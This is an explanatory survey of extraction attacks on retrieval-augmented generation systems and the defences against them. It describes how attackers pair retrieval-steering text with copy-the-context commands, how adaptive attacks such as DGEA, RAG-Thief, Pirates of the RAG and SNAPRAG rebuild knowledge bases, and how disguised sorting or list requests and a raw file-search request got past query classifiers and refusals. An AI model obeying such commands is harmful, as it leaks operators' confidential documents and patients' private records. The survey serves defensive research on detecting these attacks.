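# Detecting extraction attacks on retrieval-augmented generation: canary tokens and dual-path integrity checks

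## What an extraction attack takes from a RAG system, and how its success is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from documents it was not trained on. The documents are stored in a separate collection called the knowledge base. For each question, a search component fetches a few relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Companies use RAG for customer support and internal assistants, partly because they can update the collection without retraining the model and partly because they can keep sensitive text out of the training data.

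An extraction attack is a series of queries meant to rebuild the knowledge base from the system's answers. The attacker poses as an ordinary user and needs no password. Defences are fewer and newer than the attacks. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CanaryRAG, which hides random marker strings, called canary tokens, in the retrieved passages and checks the output for them.

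The collections can be valuable or sensitive, and often both. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list proprietary operating manuals, curated domain data and licensed documents, and point out that a thief who steals enough of the text can run a rival service by attaching it to an off-the-shelf model. Building such a collection takes effort and domain expertise, even with newer system designs, according to *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of leakage from RAG systems. The test collections in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, by Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), show the range: about 112,000 medical consultations, 517,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and the copyrighted text of the Harry Potter novels.

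### One query through the system

An imaginary health-advice service has a knowledge base of past exchanges between patients and doctors. Before anyone uses the service, the operator splits these documents into chunks, which can be sentences, paragraphs or passages of a fixed length. The system stores and retrieves each chunk as one unit. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) describes three other components of the system: a store for the chunks and their vectors, a similarity function, and a language model that generates text.

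A user now asks how long people take prednisone for an itchy rash. The system turns the question into a vector u and compares it with each stored vector v, typically by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The retriever, the component that does this ranking, returns the k chunks with the highest scores. In the earlier attack studies that Qi, Sahu and colleagues compare, k ranges from 2 to 20. Suppose this chunk comes out on top:

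> My doctor gave me 40 mg of prednisone daily for two weeks after the itchy rash spread to both arms.

The system then assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved chunks and the user's question. From this prompt, the language model, or generator, writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yao and colleagues write the answer, which is the only part the user sees, as a = G(wrapper(q, D_k(q))), where q is the query, D_k(q) the set of retrieved chunks, "wrapper" the prompt template and G the generator.

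The operator has to put the private text in the prompt, because without it the generator can't answer that this patient took the drug for two weeks. The prompt then contains both the confidential passage and text written by a stranger, and the generator may follow instructions in the stranger's text to reveal the passage.

Three answers show why leakage is hard to recognise. "One patient took prednisone for two weeks" is the service working as intended. Reciting the chunk word for word is a leak. In between lies an answer such as this one:

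> Once the itchy rash had reached both arms, the doctor prescribed a fortnight of prednisone at 40 mg a day.

A detector that compares meanings will find an output that contains everything in a chunk very close to the source, but a good answer to a detailed question is close to the source too. Xie and colleagues conclude that the difference between proper use and leakage lies in the user's intent, which similarity of meaning does not reveal. That is mostly right, though leaks also happen without hostile intent. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details from a patient's confidential file.

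Some copying is harmless. A legal assistant, for example, should quote a public statute exactly. For private collections, Xie and colleagues accept that a useful system will disclose some information, and they aim only to prevent systematic reconstruction of the collection. They think trade secrets should not be in a RAG system at all.

### What the attacker can do

Studies of extraction usually assume a black-box attacker, who can send queries and read the final answers but cannot access the index, the similarity scores or the system prompt. The attacker may adapt each query to what earlier answers revealed. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest attacks, also assumes the attacker doesn't know the embedding model, the generator, or the size and subject of the collection. Yao and colleagues assume the attacker knows roughly what the topic is, since a product's description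 tends to reveal it.

The other limit is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can send. Commercial services charge by use, and sending many requests attracts attention. Xie and colleagues allow up to 1,500 attempts in their experiments, and their threat model assumes that nobody blocks the attacker before the budget runs out. These conditions favour the attacker, which is sensible in a test of a defence.

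The share of a collection that an attack can extract depends on both the query budget and the collection's size. Yao and colleagues allow 1,000 queries against samples of 1,000 documents, with ten documents retrieved per query, which permits up to 10,000 retrievals, ten times the sample size. One of their samples comes from a collection of 171,300 biomedical documents, and the same budget could reach at most 6% of that full collection. A high percentage in such a test is evidence that the method works, but it does not reliably predict what share of a large collection would be extracted.

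Extraction is related to several other attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries only to determine whether a particular document is in the collection. In poisoning, the attacker plants malicious documents in the knowledge base to manipulate the answers. *RAGLeak* (2026) notes that this requires the ability to insert documents. In database theft, the attacker bypasses the language model by exploiting a vulnerability in the surrounding software.

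### Cases in deployed products

Two exposures in 2026 belong to that last category. On February 28, an autonomous agent run by the security firm CodeWall broke into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. It used SQL injection, which inserts database commands into input that the server fails to check. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent had access to 3.68 million chunks of the knowledge base and 46.5 million chat messages in under two hours. McKinsey said it had fixed the flaw, according to Outpost24's *How an AI Agent Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

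*When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) describes the other case, an unnamed public medical chatbot. Anyone with an ordinary browser could read the full text of its eight source documents and the 1,000 most recent patient conversations, although the chatbot generally deflected direct requests for its system prompt. Checking the generator's answers would not have helped in either case, because the data did not leave through them.

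Researchers have also extracted text from a commercial product through its answers. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked 25 custom GPTs from OpenAI's store, in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which their makers attach their own files. The researchers extracted text from all 25, using one query for 17 of them and two for the other eight. Each query yielded about 750 words on average.

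They then tried to extract as much text as they could with 100 queries. They recovered about 41% of a 77,000-word novel from a custom GPT built on the Harry Potter books, and about 3% of a 1,569,000-word set of Wikipedia articles that they had uploaded to a GPT of their own. The percentages are a little misleading, because the 3% is more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the novel.

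Confirmed cases of an outside attacker rebuilding a company's collection this way are harder to find. Most measurements come from test systems that researchers built themselves, usually with public datasets in place of private ones.

### Verbatim and implicit extraction

An attacker can extract content verbatim or implicitly. In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets the generator to copy the retrieved chunks word for word or nearly so, typically by adding an instruction to the query. In implicit extraction, the attacker asks ordinary-looking questions and pieces the content together from the replies. Implicit extraction is much harder to distinguish from normal use, but it reproduces the text less faithfully. Exact wording matters to someone who wants to resell a licensed archive, but the facts may be enough to build a rival troubleshooting assistant.

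The choice of measure largely determines which of the two looks more dangerous.

### Counting what the attacker got

Most measures of copying rest on ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts by their longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the original chunk n and the attacker's version m, then L/n is the share of the chunk that reappears and L/m the share of the attacker's text that comes from the chunk. The usual score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

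ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The chunk recovery rate is the share of all chunks that the attacker has reproduced closely enough in wording and meaning. Xie and colleagues count a chunk as recovered when the ROUGE-L score between the chunk and the attacker's copy exceeds 0.5 and the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.85. Coşğun and colleagues use only the ROUGE-L test and call the result the extraction rate.

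The coverage rate is the share of all chunks in the collection that the retriever fetched for queries that received a useful answer, whether or not the answer copied the chunks' wording. Researchers compute it after the attack from the system's retrieval logs. The attacker does not have these logs or know the size of the collection, and so cannot tell how much of it is still missing.

The prednisone chunk and its paraphrase each have 20 words. The longest series of words they share is "the itchy rash both arms", which has five words, so the paraphrase scores 10/40 = 0.25. The seven-word summary shares the four words "prednisone for two weeks" with the chunk and scores 8/27, or about 0.30. The table also includes a fragment containing only the chunk's first nine words. The embedding similarities are assumed for illustration, since the real values depend on the embedding model.

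| What the attacker receives | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity (assumed) | Recovered, both tests | Recovered, ROUGE-L alone | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraphrase with every detail | 0.25 | 0.93 | no | no | yes |
| One-line summary | 0.30 | 0.75 | no | no | yes |
| First nine words, copied | 0.62 | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |

The paraphrase reveals the dose, the duration and the spread of the rash, yet it scores below the summary, which reveals only the duration, because ROUGE-L measures shared word order regardless of meaning. The fragment shows why the second test is needed. If an attacker's text is just x consecutive words from a chunk of n words, the score is 2x/(x + n), which exceeds 0.5 when x is more than a third of n, as with seven words out of 20. Recovery rates based on ROUGE-L alone can therefore include chunks of which the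 attacker has well under half.

Coverage tends to overstate how much an attack extracted, because one useful answer counts as covering every chunk the retriever fetched for it. With k = 10, the reply "One patient took prednisone for two weeks" would count as covering ten chunks, even though nine of them may have contributed nothing.

The two measures can diverge widely. Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler, Yao and colleagues' implicit attack, against five test systems with 1,000 queries each. It recovered between 0.1% and 1.0% of the chunks by the ROUGE-L test, but its coverage rate was between 38.4% and 84.1%. For Coşğun and colleagues' own attack, which demands copies of the chunks, the two figures never differed by more than about one percentage point. A defender who tracked only the recovery rate would have concluded that RAGCrawler failed. However, the coverage rate does not show how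 many of the facts in those chunks reached the attacker, so the actual loss lies somewhere between the two figures.

Some percentages in this literature have a different denominator. The retrieval score that Qi, Sahu and colleagues use divides the distinct target chunks retrieved by the total number of retrievals, including repeats. If ten queries fetch ten chunks each and 60 of the 100 are distinct targets, the score is 60%, whether the knowledge base holds 100 chunks or a million. The score measures how efficiently the attacker used the retrievals, so it isn't comparable to a recovery rate.

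Detection is measured in queries instead of chunks. The true positive rate is the share of attack queries that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags. A detector that flags 190 of 200 attack queries and 10 of 10,000 harmless ones has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Calculating both rates requires labeling each query as an attack or as harmless. This is easy when a query demands a copy of the context. But a patient and a program extracting the collection could ask the question about prednisone in exactly the same words. The researcher who built the test knows which of them asked, while the detector can use only the query, the retrieved chunks and the answer. A true positive rate measured on demands for copies therefore doesn't show how well the detector catches attacks that ask ordinary questions.

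## How attackers make the system copy out its documents

To copy a chunk out of a RAG system, an attacker has to influence two components with one message. The retriever must fetch the chunk, and the generator must then repeat it instead of using it to answer a question. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, gave the query a form that most later attacks have kept:

query = {information} + {command}

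The information part resembles the documents the attacker wants, which steers the retriever toward them. The command part instructs the generator to repeat the text in its prompt. In an attack on the imaginary health-advice service, the information part could be a sentence about itchy rashes, and the command part could be a request for a word-for-word copy of the context. Stealing a chatbot's system prompt is easier because that text stays the same from one query to the next and the attacker has no retriever to steer.

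Qi, Sahu and colleagues express the attacker's aim over a whole series of queries as a formula. Let A be the text of all the answers together, D the knowledge base and D* the part of it that the attacker wants. The attacker tries to maximise

φ(A, D*) − λ φ(A, D \ D*)

where φ measures how much of a set of documents the answers cover, D \ D* is everything the attacker does not want, and λ is the weight of the penalty for collecting it. For an attacker who wants the entire collection, D* = D, so the second term disappears and only coverage matters. The command stays the same throughout the series, which means that all the variety has to come from the information part.

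The command interferes with retrieval because the retriever embeds the whole message. Zeng and colleagues compared four options, from no command to a long one, and found that a medium-length command worked best. With the long command, the retriever fetched fewer different documents, probably because the same words filled most of every query. With no command or a very short one, it fetched a wider range, but the generator copied little.

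A heavily weighted command gives different queries similar vectors. As a simplification, suppose a query's vector is a·i + b·c, where i and c are unit vectors for the information and the command, at right angles to each other. If two queries use the same command but their information vectors are at right angles because their subjects are unrelated, their cosine similarity is b²/(a² + b²). That is 0.5 if the two parts have equal weight and 0.8 if the command has twice the weight of the information. Real embedding models don't combine the parts this neatly.

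### The first attacks: fixed lists of queries

The first two attacks of this kind date from February 2024, and both took their information parts from existing text. Zeng and colleagues used 250 passages from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Their test system retrieved two documents per query, so 250 queries could fetch at most 500. With the Enron emails as the knowledge base and GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator, the queries fetched 452 different emails and produced 208 distinct outputs that closely resembled stored text. This was a worrying result for such a crude method, although 208 emails are only about 0.04% of a collection of 500,000.

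They also targeted particular content. For medical records, the information part named a disease, and for emails it used words that often come just before a phone number or an address. With the same generator, 250 medical queries yielded 148 patient dialogues about the chosen diseases, and 250 email queries yielded 205 pieces of personal information.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at the command. They built a knowledge base from 1,165 Wikipedia articles written after November 1, 2023, too recent for their models to have memorised. Then they sent 230 questions from an older question set, each with an instruction to copy the text that came before it. It hardly mattered that the questions had little to do with the articles, because a standard retriever returns the k nearest chunks however far away they are. An attacker can therefore start without knowing what the collection is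 about.

The generators copied readily. The ROUGE-L overlap between the output and the retrieved text, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 80 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and 90 for the largest (70 billion). Qwen1.5-Chat, with 72 billion, reached 99. Size was not the only factor, since SOLAR, with 10.7 billion, scored just 46. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, made a much bigger difference, raising the overlap by an average of 66 points in four pairs of models. This is awkward for defenders because the same training makes the model useful as an assistant.

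OpenAI's custom GPTs refused the plain instruction or returned nothing. The researchers got around this by asking for the raw output of the GPTs' built-in file search. Later work automated the process of finding a working command. *MARAGE* (2025) uses an optimisation procedure to find a string that makes the generator copy out its documents, and the attacker appends that string to the query.

Early generators often copied only part of what they received. When Zeng and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from one to four, the amount leaked grew much more slowly than the amount retrieved, because the model tended to copy from just one document. Later the same year, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi put 20 documents in the prompt (*Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, 2024). On average, Gemini 1.0 Pro returned about 4 of them, GPT-4o mini 15 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 18.

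An attacker who works from a fixed list of queries can't follow up on what the answers reveal, whatever command the queries include. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a study of extraction from systems that also hold images, points out this weakness. Some queries fetch chunks that the attacker already has, and the list may miss whole subjects.

### From single leaks to a copy of the collection

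Adaptive attacks use a loop instead of a list of queries. Without supervision, a program sends a query, extracts the copied chunks from the answer, discards any it already has, and uses the rest to choose the next query.

Generators add greetings and comments around the copied chunks, so the command usually asks for a fixed format, such as a marker before and after each chunk, to make the chunks easier to extract. In *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected the standard templates that popular RAG frameworks wrap around retrieved text and wrote search patterns to match them.

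The generator can copy out retrieved chunks with little loss. In one test, Coşğun and colleagues gave their attack program the chunks directly, as if the generator had copied them perfectly. The program needed 412 queries to collect half the knowledge base, compared with 453 when it relied on the generator's answers.

Removing duplicates takes more than exact matching, since a generator may change a few words each time it copies the same chunk. Coşğun and colleagues apply three tests. The program rejects a new chunk if it is identical to a stored one, if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.95, or if it has a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.55 with any of its five nearest neighbours. If the tests missed duplicates, the attacker would waste queries on text it already has, but tests that are too strict discard new text. For example, a second patient's record that differed from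 the prednisone chunk only in the dose would score 0.95 on ROUGE-L, and the program would discard it.

### Choosing the next query

The attacks differ mainly in the last step of the loop, where the attacker guesses what the missing chunks contain. The stolen chunks are the only clues, and each attack extrapolates from them differently.

Cohen and colleagues try to retrieve documents as different as possible from those they have already stolen. Their Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA) averages the vectors of all the stolen documents and constructs a target vector with low similarity to that average. Because the query must be text, the program then searches for text whose embedding lies near the target. It starts with the command followed by some filler characters. At each position in the filler, it tries 512 random tokens and keeps any that bring the embedding of the whole message closer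 to the target. Since the embedding includes the command, the search can choose filler that compensates for the command's effect on retrieval.

DGEA extracted 80.6% of a collection of 1,000 medical dialogues with 800 queries and 20 documents per query. Random tokens extracted less than 20%, as did a variant that aimed at vectors typical of English text without using earlier answers. The share DGEA extracted fell to 64.5% with ten documents per query and 43.4% with five. Across five embedding models, it ranged from 80.4% to 98.8%.

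DGEA is limited because the attacker must know which embedding model the target uses and be able to run it. *Pirates of the RAG* compares versions with and without this knowledge on three test systems. Without it, recovery after 300 attempts fell from 37.6% to 25.1%, from 14.6% to 3.3% and from 26.0% to 8.9%. The two versions also ran against different generators, so the missing embedding model may not explain the whole drop. DGEA is also slow. The version with full knowledge takes 15 to 19 minutes to prepare each query.

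Jiang and colleagues instead build new queries from the stolen text, in an attack they first called RAG-Thief and later CopyBreakRAG. It relies on the operator having cut longer documents into chunks, so that most chunks have a neighbour that continues them. A small language model on the attacker's side reads a stolen chunk and writes five passages that might come before it and five that might come after. Each passage becomes the information part of a new query. From the prednisone chunk, the model might invent a follow-up visit at which the doctor lowers the dose, and the retriever would return records of real visits that resemble it. Where neighbouring chunks overlap, the program can also use a chunk's first and last lines unchanged.

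This works until the attacker has extracted all the nearby chunks. One query in ten is therefore a random text, which the program accepts only if its similarity to every stolen chunk is below 0.6. Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on collections of 100 chunks, with three chunks per query and 200 queries. It recovered 60% to 63% of the medical and email collections and 76% to 78% of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel, where each chunk continues the last. The fixed questions of Qi, Zhang and colleagues recovered between 8% and 19% under the same conditions. However, the collections were small compared with the query budget, which allowed 600 retrievals, six times the number of chunks in each collection.

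*Pirates of the RAG* builds its queries around topics. A helper model extracts keywords, called anchors, from each stolen chunk, such as "prednisone" and "rash". Each anchor has a relevance score, and the program randomly draws three at a time, favouring those with higher scores. The helper model writes a short text around them, and the program adds one of four commands. If the answer contains no chunks, the program tries the next command.

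The scores then change according to the result. New anchors start at the highest score currently in the list. If a query brings back a chunk that the attacker already has, the anchors in that chunk lose relevance:

new relevance = old relevance − γ

To find γ for an anchor, the program compares the duplicate chunk with all the anchors and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The anchor's share is its penalty, averaged over the duplicates if there are several. Topics that keep returning duplicates therefore score lower and lower, and the attack stops when every score has reached zero. The attacker can thus decide when to stop without knowing the size of the collection.

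On three systems with 1,000 chunks each, the attack recovered 56.2%, 20.1% and 27.4% of the chunks after 300 attempts. When left to run until it stopped by itself, it recovered 95.8%, 78.8% and 88.8%. In the system with the lowest figures, the retriever fetched 34.5% of the chunks in the first 300 attempts, but the attacker recovered only 20.1% because the generator, Phi-3.5-mini, often failed to copy them.

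A newer attack, *ALDEN* (2026), estimates how the documents are distributed and uses active learning to choose the most informative next query. It needs a dedicated graphics processor to produce each query.

### SNAPRAG: changing the stolen text itself

SNAPRAG, an attack by Coşğun and colleagues, doesn't use a helper model. It takes a stolen chunk and replaces some of its tokens until its meaning is far enough from the original. The prednisone chunk might still have the form of a patient's report, but with a different drug and symptom. The result doesn't have to be readable, as long as the retriever maps it to a new region.

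The program runs an embedding model on the attacker's own machine. Let v(T) be the vector of the altered text T, and let E be a set of vectors to avoid, which at first contains only the vector of the original chunk. The program tries to maximise

L(T) = −(1/|E|) Σ cos(v(T), e), summed over all e in E

so a high score means a low average similarity to everything in E. Trying out every possible replacement would take far too long. The gradient of L gives an estimate of how much each replacement would help, and the program uses it to rank the candidates. It keeps the ten most promising versions of the text side by side, changes up to three tokens in each per step, and stops after 300 steps at the latest.

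For each chunk, the program first finds the lowest similarity to the chunk that a query can reach. It then sets six similarity targets, evenly spaced from that value up to 0.93, and produces one query for each. It adds each finished query to E, so the next one must differ from the earlier queries as well as from the chunk. It sends the least similar queries for all chunks first, then the more similar ones. It attaches the command only when it sends a query, because the shared words would otherwise make all the candidates more alike.

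SNAPRAG works without the target's embedding model, so it needs roughly the same texts to be far apart in the attacker's model as in the target's. The results suggest that they are.

Coşğun and colleagues compared SNAPRAG with RAG-Thief and Pirates on five test systems, each with 1,000 documents and a small generator from the Llama or Phi family. They allowed 2,000 queries on the first three systems and 1,000 on the other two. The first figure in each cell below is the share of chunks recovered within that budget, measured by ROUGE-L alone. The second is the number of queries needed to recover half the collection. Where the second figure exceeds the query budget, the run continued past the budget.

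| Knowledge base | Chunks per query | Queries allowed | SNAPRAG | Pirates | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7%; 997 | 61.0%; 1,379 | 16.5%; never |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5%; 942 | 53.2%; 1,671 | 56.2%; 1,186 |
| Neural Bridge (mixed topics) | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3%; 453 | 71.6%; 798 | 48.7%; 2,112 |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1%; 219 | 51.9%; 923 | 84.0%; 259 |
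| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9%; 208 | 41.7%; 1,409 | 77.0%; 411 |

SNAPRAG beat the better of its two rivals on every system, by 7.7 to 19.9 percentage points. RAG-Thief stopped by itself after 350 queries on the biomedical collection.

Some of SNAPRAG's lead comes from its command rather than its choice of queries, but a command that suits one combination of attack and target can fail with another. Coşğun and colleagues also ran the two older attacks with SNAPRAG's command and its method of cutting out chunks. Pirates then needed 855 queries instead of 1,671 to recover half of the Wikipedia collection, fewer than SNAPRAG's 942. On Neural Bridge, the same change made Pirates much worse, and it still hadn't recovered half after 10,000 queries. RAG-Thief improved from 16.5% to 44.6% on BioASQ but fell from 56.2% to 17.4% on Wikipedia.

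SNAPRAG's own settings matter less. When the researchers varied them one at a time on Neural Bridge, recovery after 1,000 queries stayed between 64.1% and 70.8%. The lowest result was still well above the 55.7% that Pirates reached with the same number of queries.

*LeakDojo* gives another reason to treat any ranking of attacks with caution, because the order can change with the generator. On the Enron emails, Pirates leaked 88.3% by that study's measure when the generator was Gemini 3 Flash, but 6.8% when it was DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek-V3, RAG-Thief leaked the most, at 64.4%. What the retriever fetched hardly changed between generators, so the difference came from whether the generator reproduced it.

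The attacks are cheap but slow. Coşğun and colleagues estimate from the tokens used in a separate set of runs that extracting half of each collection with SNAPRAG would cost between about $7 and $12 at the prices of GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. That assumes a larger model would respond as the small ones did. Multiplying the average time per query by the number of queries gives between 22 and 27 hours for each collection, with one graphics processor for the attacker and one for the target.

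### Why each new chunk costs more than the last

All of these attacks slow down as they proceed. The simplest reason is arithmetic. If the attacker already holds a share s of the collection and each query fetches k chunks at random, then on average k(1 − s) of them are new. The cost of one new chunk is therefore

1 / (k(1 − s)) queries

With k = 5, this is 0.2 queries at the start, 0.4 when the attacker has half the collection, and 2 when they have nine-tenths.

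SNAPRAG's results show the same rise, but at a higher level. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the numbers of queries and recovered chunks in the comparison above. The last column shows how many queries would be enough to reach half if each query fetched k chunks at random and the generator copied them all.

| Knowledge base | Queries per new chunk, first half | Queries per new chunk, after that | Queries to half, random retrieval |
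|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 2.0 | 5.1 | 231 |
| Wikipedia | 1.9 | 5.7 | 139 |
| Neural Bridge | 0.9 | 5.3 | 139 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.4 | 1.9 | 69 |
| SciDocs | 0.4 | 1.7 | 69 |

SNAPRAG is designed to avoid repetition, but it needed three to seven times as many queries as random retrieval would because an attacker can't draw chunks at random. The retriever returns the chunks nearest to the query, and some chunks are easier to reach than others. A record of a common complaint is close to many more possible queries than a record of a rare one. The attacker collects the easy chunks early, so the rest are harder to reach than average. Queries made from stolen text also tend to land near text that has already been stolen. Refusals and incomplete copies further increase the number of queries needed.

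In long runs of the Pirates attack, each additional chunk took far more attempts to extract. On its medical test system, the first 300 attempts yielded about 560 chunks, nearly two per attempt. The next 400 or so chunks took another 4,000 attempts, about ten per chunk. A single attempt could involve several queries.

An average over the whole attack can therefore mislead. On BioASQ, RAG-Thief used 2.12 queries per recovered chunk and SNAPRAG used 2.87, but RAG-Thief's average was lower only because it stopped after 350 queries, while new chunks were still easy to find.

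Most of the damage therefore comes early. On SciDocs, the attacker had half the collection after 208 queries and needed nearly 800 more to get most of the rest. An alarm that goes off after several hundred queries would be too late for a collection of this size.

### What a detector can use

Every attack described here needs many queries, and the number grows with the size of the collection. Even if each query retrieved ten random chunks, taking half of the collection would require about 69 queries for 1,000 documents and about 6,900 for 100,000. Query volume alone is still a weak signal, because a busy employee may well ask a few hundred questions in a month, and an attacker can spread queries over time or over several accounts.

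Copying is the more useful signal because these attacks depend on it both to obtain the text and to build the next query. DGEA averages the vectors of the copied chunks, RAG-Thief generates continuations of them, Pirates extracts anchors from them, and SNAPRAG alters their tokens. Attacks that ask ordinary questions, such as RAGCrawler and the one in *Silent Leaks*, don't need copies.

Changing the information part doesn't free the attacker from this dependence. Neither does changing the command, since any command that works must still get the chunks into the answer more or less intact. A generator that copies a whole chunk will also copy a meaningless string inside it, so Xie and colleagues can look for a string that doesn't belong in an ordinary answer.

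## Filters on queries, retrieved text and answers

Most defences against extraction filter content. An operator can refuse a suspicious query, discard retrieved chunks that have little to do with it, tell the generator how to use the remaining ones, or compare the answer with its sources before showing it to the user. Each of these filters stops only some attacks.

### Six attacks against four defences

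Earlier studies used different datasets, embedding models and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences under the same conditions and presented the results at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. They used the medical, Enron and Harry Potter collections and a Pokémon encyclopedia with about 1,300 entries.

Three of the attacks fill the information part of the query more or less at random, with random tokens, random sentences written by a language model, or text whose embedding resembles that of a randomly drawn Wikipedia passage. The other three are DGEA, RAG-Thief and IKEA. IKEA, which comes from *Silent Leaks*, asks ordinary-looking questions. The other five attacks all attach the same command to copy the context.

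The four defences are a classifier that rejects suspicious queries, a minimum similarity for retrieved chunks, a system prompt that forbids revealing raw or private text, and an instruction to summarise.

The benchmark scores retrieval and generation separately, because an attack can fail at either. The retrieval score is the share of retrievals that fetched a new target chunk. The generation score measures how closely the answers match what the retriever fetched:

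generation score = Σ ψ(A_t, R_t) / Σ |R_t|, both summed over all queries t

A_t is the answer to query t, R_t is the set of chunks retrieved for it, and ψ is a similarity measure, either ROUGE-L for wording or cosine similarity for meaning. A combined score counts only target chunks that the retriever fetched and the generator reproduced closely enough. The success rate is the share of queries for which the retriever fetched at least one target chunk and a language model judged the answer informative.

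The generation score ψ puts IKEA at a disadvantage. For attacks that demand copies, ψ adds up one similarity per chunk and divides by k, so a perfect copy of all k chunks scores 1. IKEA's answers blend several chunks into one paragraph, which the researchers compare with all the chunks joined together. This yields a single similarity of at most 1, so as the formula is written, IKEA cannot score above 1/k, however much its answers reveal. Its low generation scores are therefore weak evidence that little leaked.

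### Classifying the query

The query classifier in the benchmark is a language model that labels each query as malicious or not. The system rejects flagged queries before retrieval, so they cannot leak anything. This blocked most queries from the five attacks that demand copies. IKEA's queries passed because they contain no such demand.

The weakness of explicit commands against filters was expected. *Pirates of the RAG* acknowledged that a safeguard against injection-like commands might block its attack, and *Silent Leaks* presented IKEA as a way to avoid such detection.

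An attacker can also keep the demand for copies but disguise it. *LeakDojo* tested a classifier built on GPT-4.1 mini that labels queries safe, unsafe or unknown. The classifier removes any extraction command it finds and passes on the rest, so a genuine question in the same message still gets an answer. The researchers then wrote two requests that look like routine tasks. One asks the system to sort the documents by relevance and keep their original text, and the other asks for the text as a Python list.

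The table shows results for three attacks on a collection of financial questions and answers, with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator and 200 queries per attack. Each figure is the number of distinct chunks leaked, as a share of the maximum the queries could have retrieved. The "fixed questions" come from templates that a language model filled in. Prompt Guard 2 is a small model trained to detect prompt injection, and Llama Guard 3 is a general safety model. The overlap filter checks the answer for copied text.

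| Request and filter | Fixed questions | Pirates | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no filter | 57.5% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| Plain request, query classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain request, Prompt Guard 2 | 0.1% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain request, Llama Guard 3 | 56.8% | 48.7% | 30.8% |
| Sorting request, query classifier | 47.8% | 51.7% | 11.5% |
| Sorting request, Prompt Guard 2 | 47.2% | 52.1% | 10.1% |
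| Sorting request, Llama Guard 3 | 57.4% | 58.5% | 44.2% |
| Sorting request, query classifier and overlap filter | 21.4% | 20.5% | 3.2% |

The classifier almost eliminated leakage from plain requests, but when Pirates used the sorting request, leakage was slightly higher than with a plain request and no filter. The generator can also be more likely to follow the disguised request than a plain one. Without any defence, the fixed attack of Zeng and colleagues produced only 7.3% leakage because DeepSeek-V3 mostly did not follow its command. With the sorting request, leakage rose to 50.9% despite the classifier.

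A stricter classifier could learn to reject these two requests, but it might also reject common, legitimate requests to sort, list or reformat documents, because its only input is the text of the query.

### Filtering and re-ranking the chunks

A similarity threshold discards any chunk whose similarity to the query is too low, even if it is among the top k, so a query on an unrelated subject may fetch nothing.

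The copying command itself makes it harder for an attacker to reach the threshold. In the simplified model of a query's vector as a·i + b·c, with i for the information and c for the command, a chunk that points in exactly the same direction as i has a similarity to the query of

a / √(a² + b²)

The score is 0.71 when the two parts have equal weight and 0.45 when the command has twice the weight of the information. A patient's question that asks for the same information without a command would score 1.

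In the tests by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, the threshold hurt most the attacks that aim at distant regions of the embedding space. These are the average retrieval scores over the four collections:

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
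| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |

IKEA's score went up under the defence, probably because it measures the share of retrieved chunks that are new to the attacker. The threshold reduces the total number of retrievals, so this share rises if the threshold removes mostly chunks that the attacker already has. The attacker may still end up with fewer chunks overall.

The researchers also varied the threshold. Raising it from −1 to 0 changed nothing, since nearly all similarities were above zero. At 0.3, DGEA and the three random attacks became much less effective, while RAG-Thief and IKEA were less affected. On the medical collection, the similarities for those two attacks centred on about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for DGEA and random embeddings. At 0.5 and 0.7, retrieval scores fell close to zero for nearly all the attacks. But recall also dropped sharply between 0.3 and 0.7, so the retriever missed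 many of the chunks that ordinary questions need. The operator can't block RAG-Thief and IKEA this way without making the system much less useful.

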